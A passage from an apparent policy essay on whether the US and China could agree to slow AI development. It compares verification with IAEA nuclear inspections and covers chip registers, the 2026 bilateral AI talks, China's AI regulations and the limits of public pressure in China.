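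But they may make an agreement harder. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see an offer to pace AI the same way if it came with a permanent ban on advanced chips, which some members of Congress were trying to pass in early December.

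### How nuclear inspectors work

An agreement to slow down would need verification, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material:

1. The country declares its nuclear sites and how much uranium and plutonium each one holds.
2. Each site keeps accounts. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left.
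3. Inspectors visit, weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals to record what happens between visits. If they find only 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the agency treats as enough for a bomb.
4. If the country cannot explain the difference, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot punish anyone.

In 1992, inspectors' samples taken under this system showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But North Korea expelled the inspectors ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006.

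Inspectors did much worse with undeclared nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran part of a secret nuclear weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly. They were checking declared material and had little right to look elsewhere. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. An Iranian exile group, rather than the IAEA, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors then took swabs in Iran and found traces of highly enriched uranium.

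### Counting chips and watching data centres

| Nuclear inspection | Possible AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of uranium and plutonium | A register of advanced chips by serial number | Inspectors can count chips exactly, but companies install huge numbers every year |
| Visits and samples | Visits to data centres and checks on what chips have been doing | The same chip can train a model or answer customers' questions |
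| Satellite images and swabs to find secret sites | Satellite images and records of power use | Large sites are hard to hide, but software leaves no dust |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted individually. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% could lose ten bombs' worth without anyone being sure. The November export rule already requires suppliers to keep records of who uses chips abroad, and an inspectorate could build on these. It would also have to find chips that were never recorded, which can be slow. American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, then passed the case on. They restricted its purchases only in November 2026, after newspapers had written about it.

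Inspectors could check a random sample of a country's registered chips instead of every one. If a forbidden training run used 1% of the chips, checking 300 would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check it later. No country had such a system in general use by the end of 2026, and chip owners would need convincing that it would not leak their secrets.

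The IAEA is also an awkward model for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them and three other states keep nuclear weapons, and the agency does not limit their arsenals. An agreement on pacing would be more like New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, when relations collapsed over Ukraine.

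### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised another meeting by November. The texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the Chinese announcement was nearly the same but kept the term "AI".

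Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Trump promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

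The incident channel was still mostly an idea. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States had no federal law requiring this. The channel therefore depends on national regulation, which weakens the argument that Washington should wait for Beijing before regulating.

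Neither summit produced a limit on the pace of development. Kyle Chan expects no arms-control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. The study of the Baruch Plan in Hatz's review offers slightly more hope. According to that study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop weapons spreading further. A serious accident with AI agents might give Washington and Beijing a similar common interest, though July's attack on Hugging Face led only to talks.

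The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes many more countries but has even less power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and limited both to non-military AI. Governments can exchange views in the dialogue, but it cannot bind them. A month later, a White House official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The panel could still help by giving rival governments an independent account of the risks.

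### China's own rules

In some respects, China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test models with at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the ones it shouldn't answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

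Chinese officials can block a public release, the power Amodei wants an American agency to have, but they use it largely to control political content. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so they would not have applied to most of the incidents that alarmed American researchers in 2026. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control over AI, but it is guidance rather than law and does not limit how fast companies may train new models.

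### Public pressure without elections

Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that ignores them, but protests have stopped or moved particular projects. In July 2013 officials in Jiangmen, in southern China, cancelled a planned uranium-processing plant the day after residents marched against it. In 2007 protesters in Xiamen got a chemical plant moved to another city, Zhangzhou, where it later exploded twice.

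In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to 2,103 county governments to test how local officials respond to such pressure. About a third replied to an ordinary request, and noticeably more replied when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. But Gary King, Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism while deleting posts that might bring people together to protest. Residents can sometimes win a quick local dispute, but they would struggle to build a national campaign like the Nuclear Freeze.

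Public anger may also have influenced China's rules on algorithms. In 2020 a magazine described how delivery companies' software pushed riders to drive dangerously. Regulations that took effect in 2022 required such companies to protect workers' pay, hours and rest. As with American data centres, people objected to a harm they could see in their own lives.

Public demand for slower AI is less visible in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online panels in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, and people may be cautious about criticising a technology the state promotes. Even so, campaigners in democracies have little reason to expect a matching movement in China. They would probably do better to seek allies among Chinese scientists and officials who already worry about losing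 control of AI.
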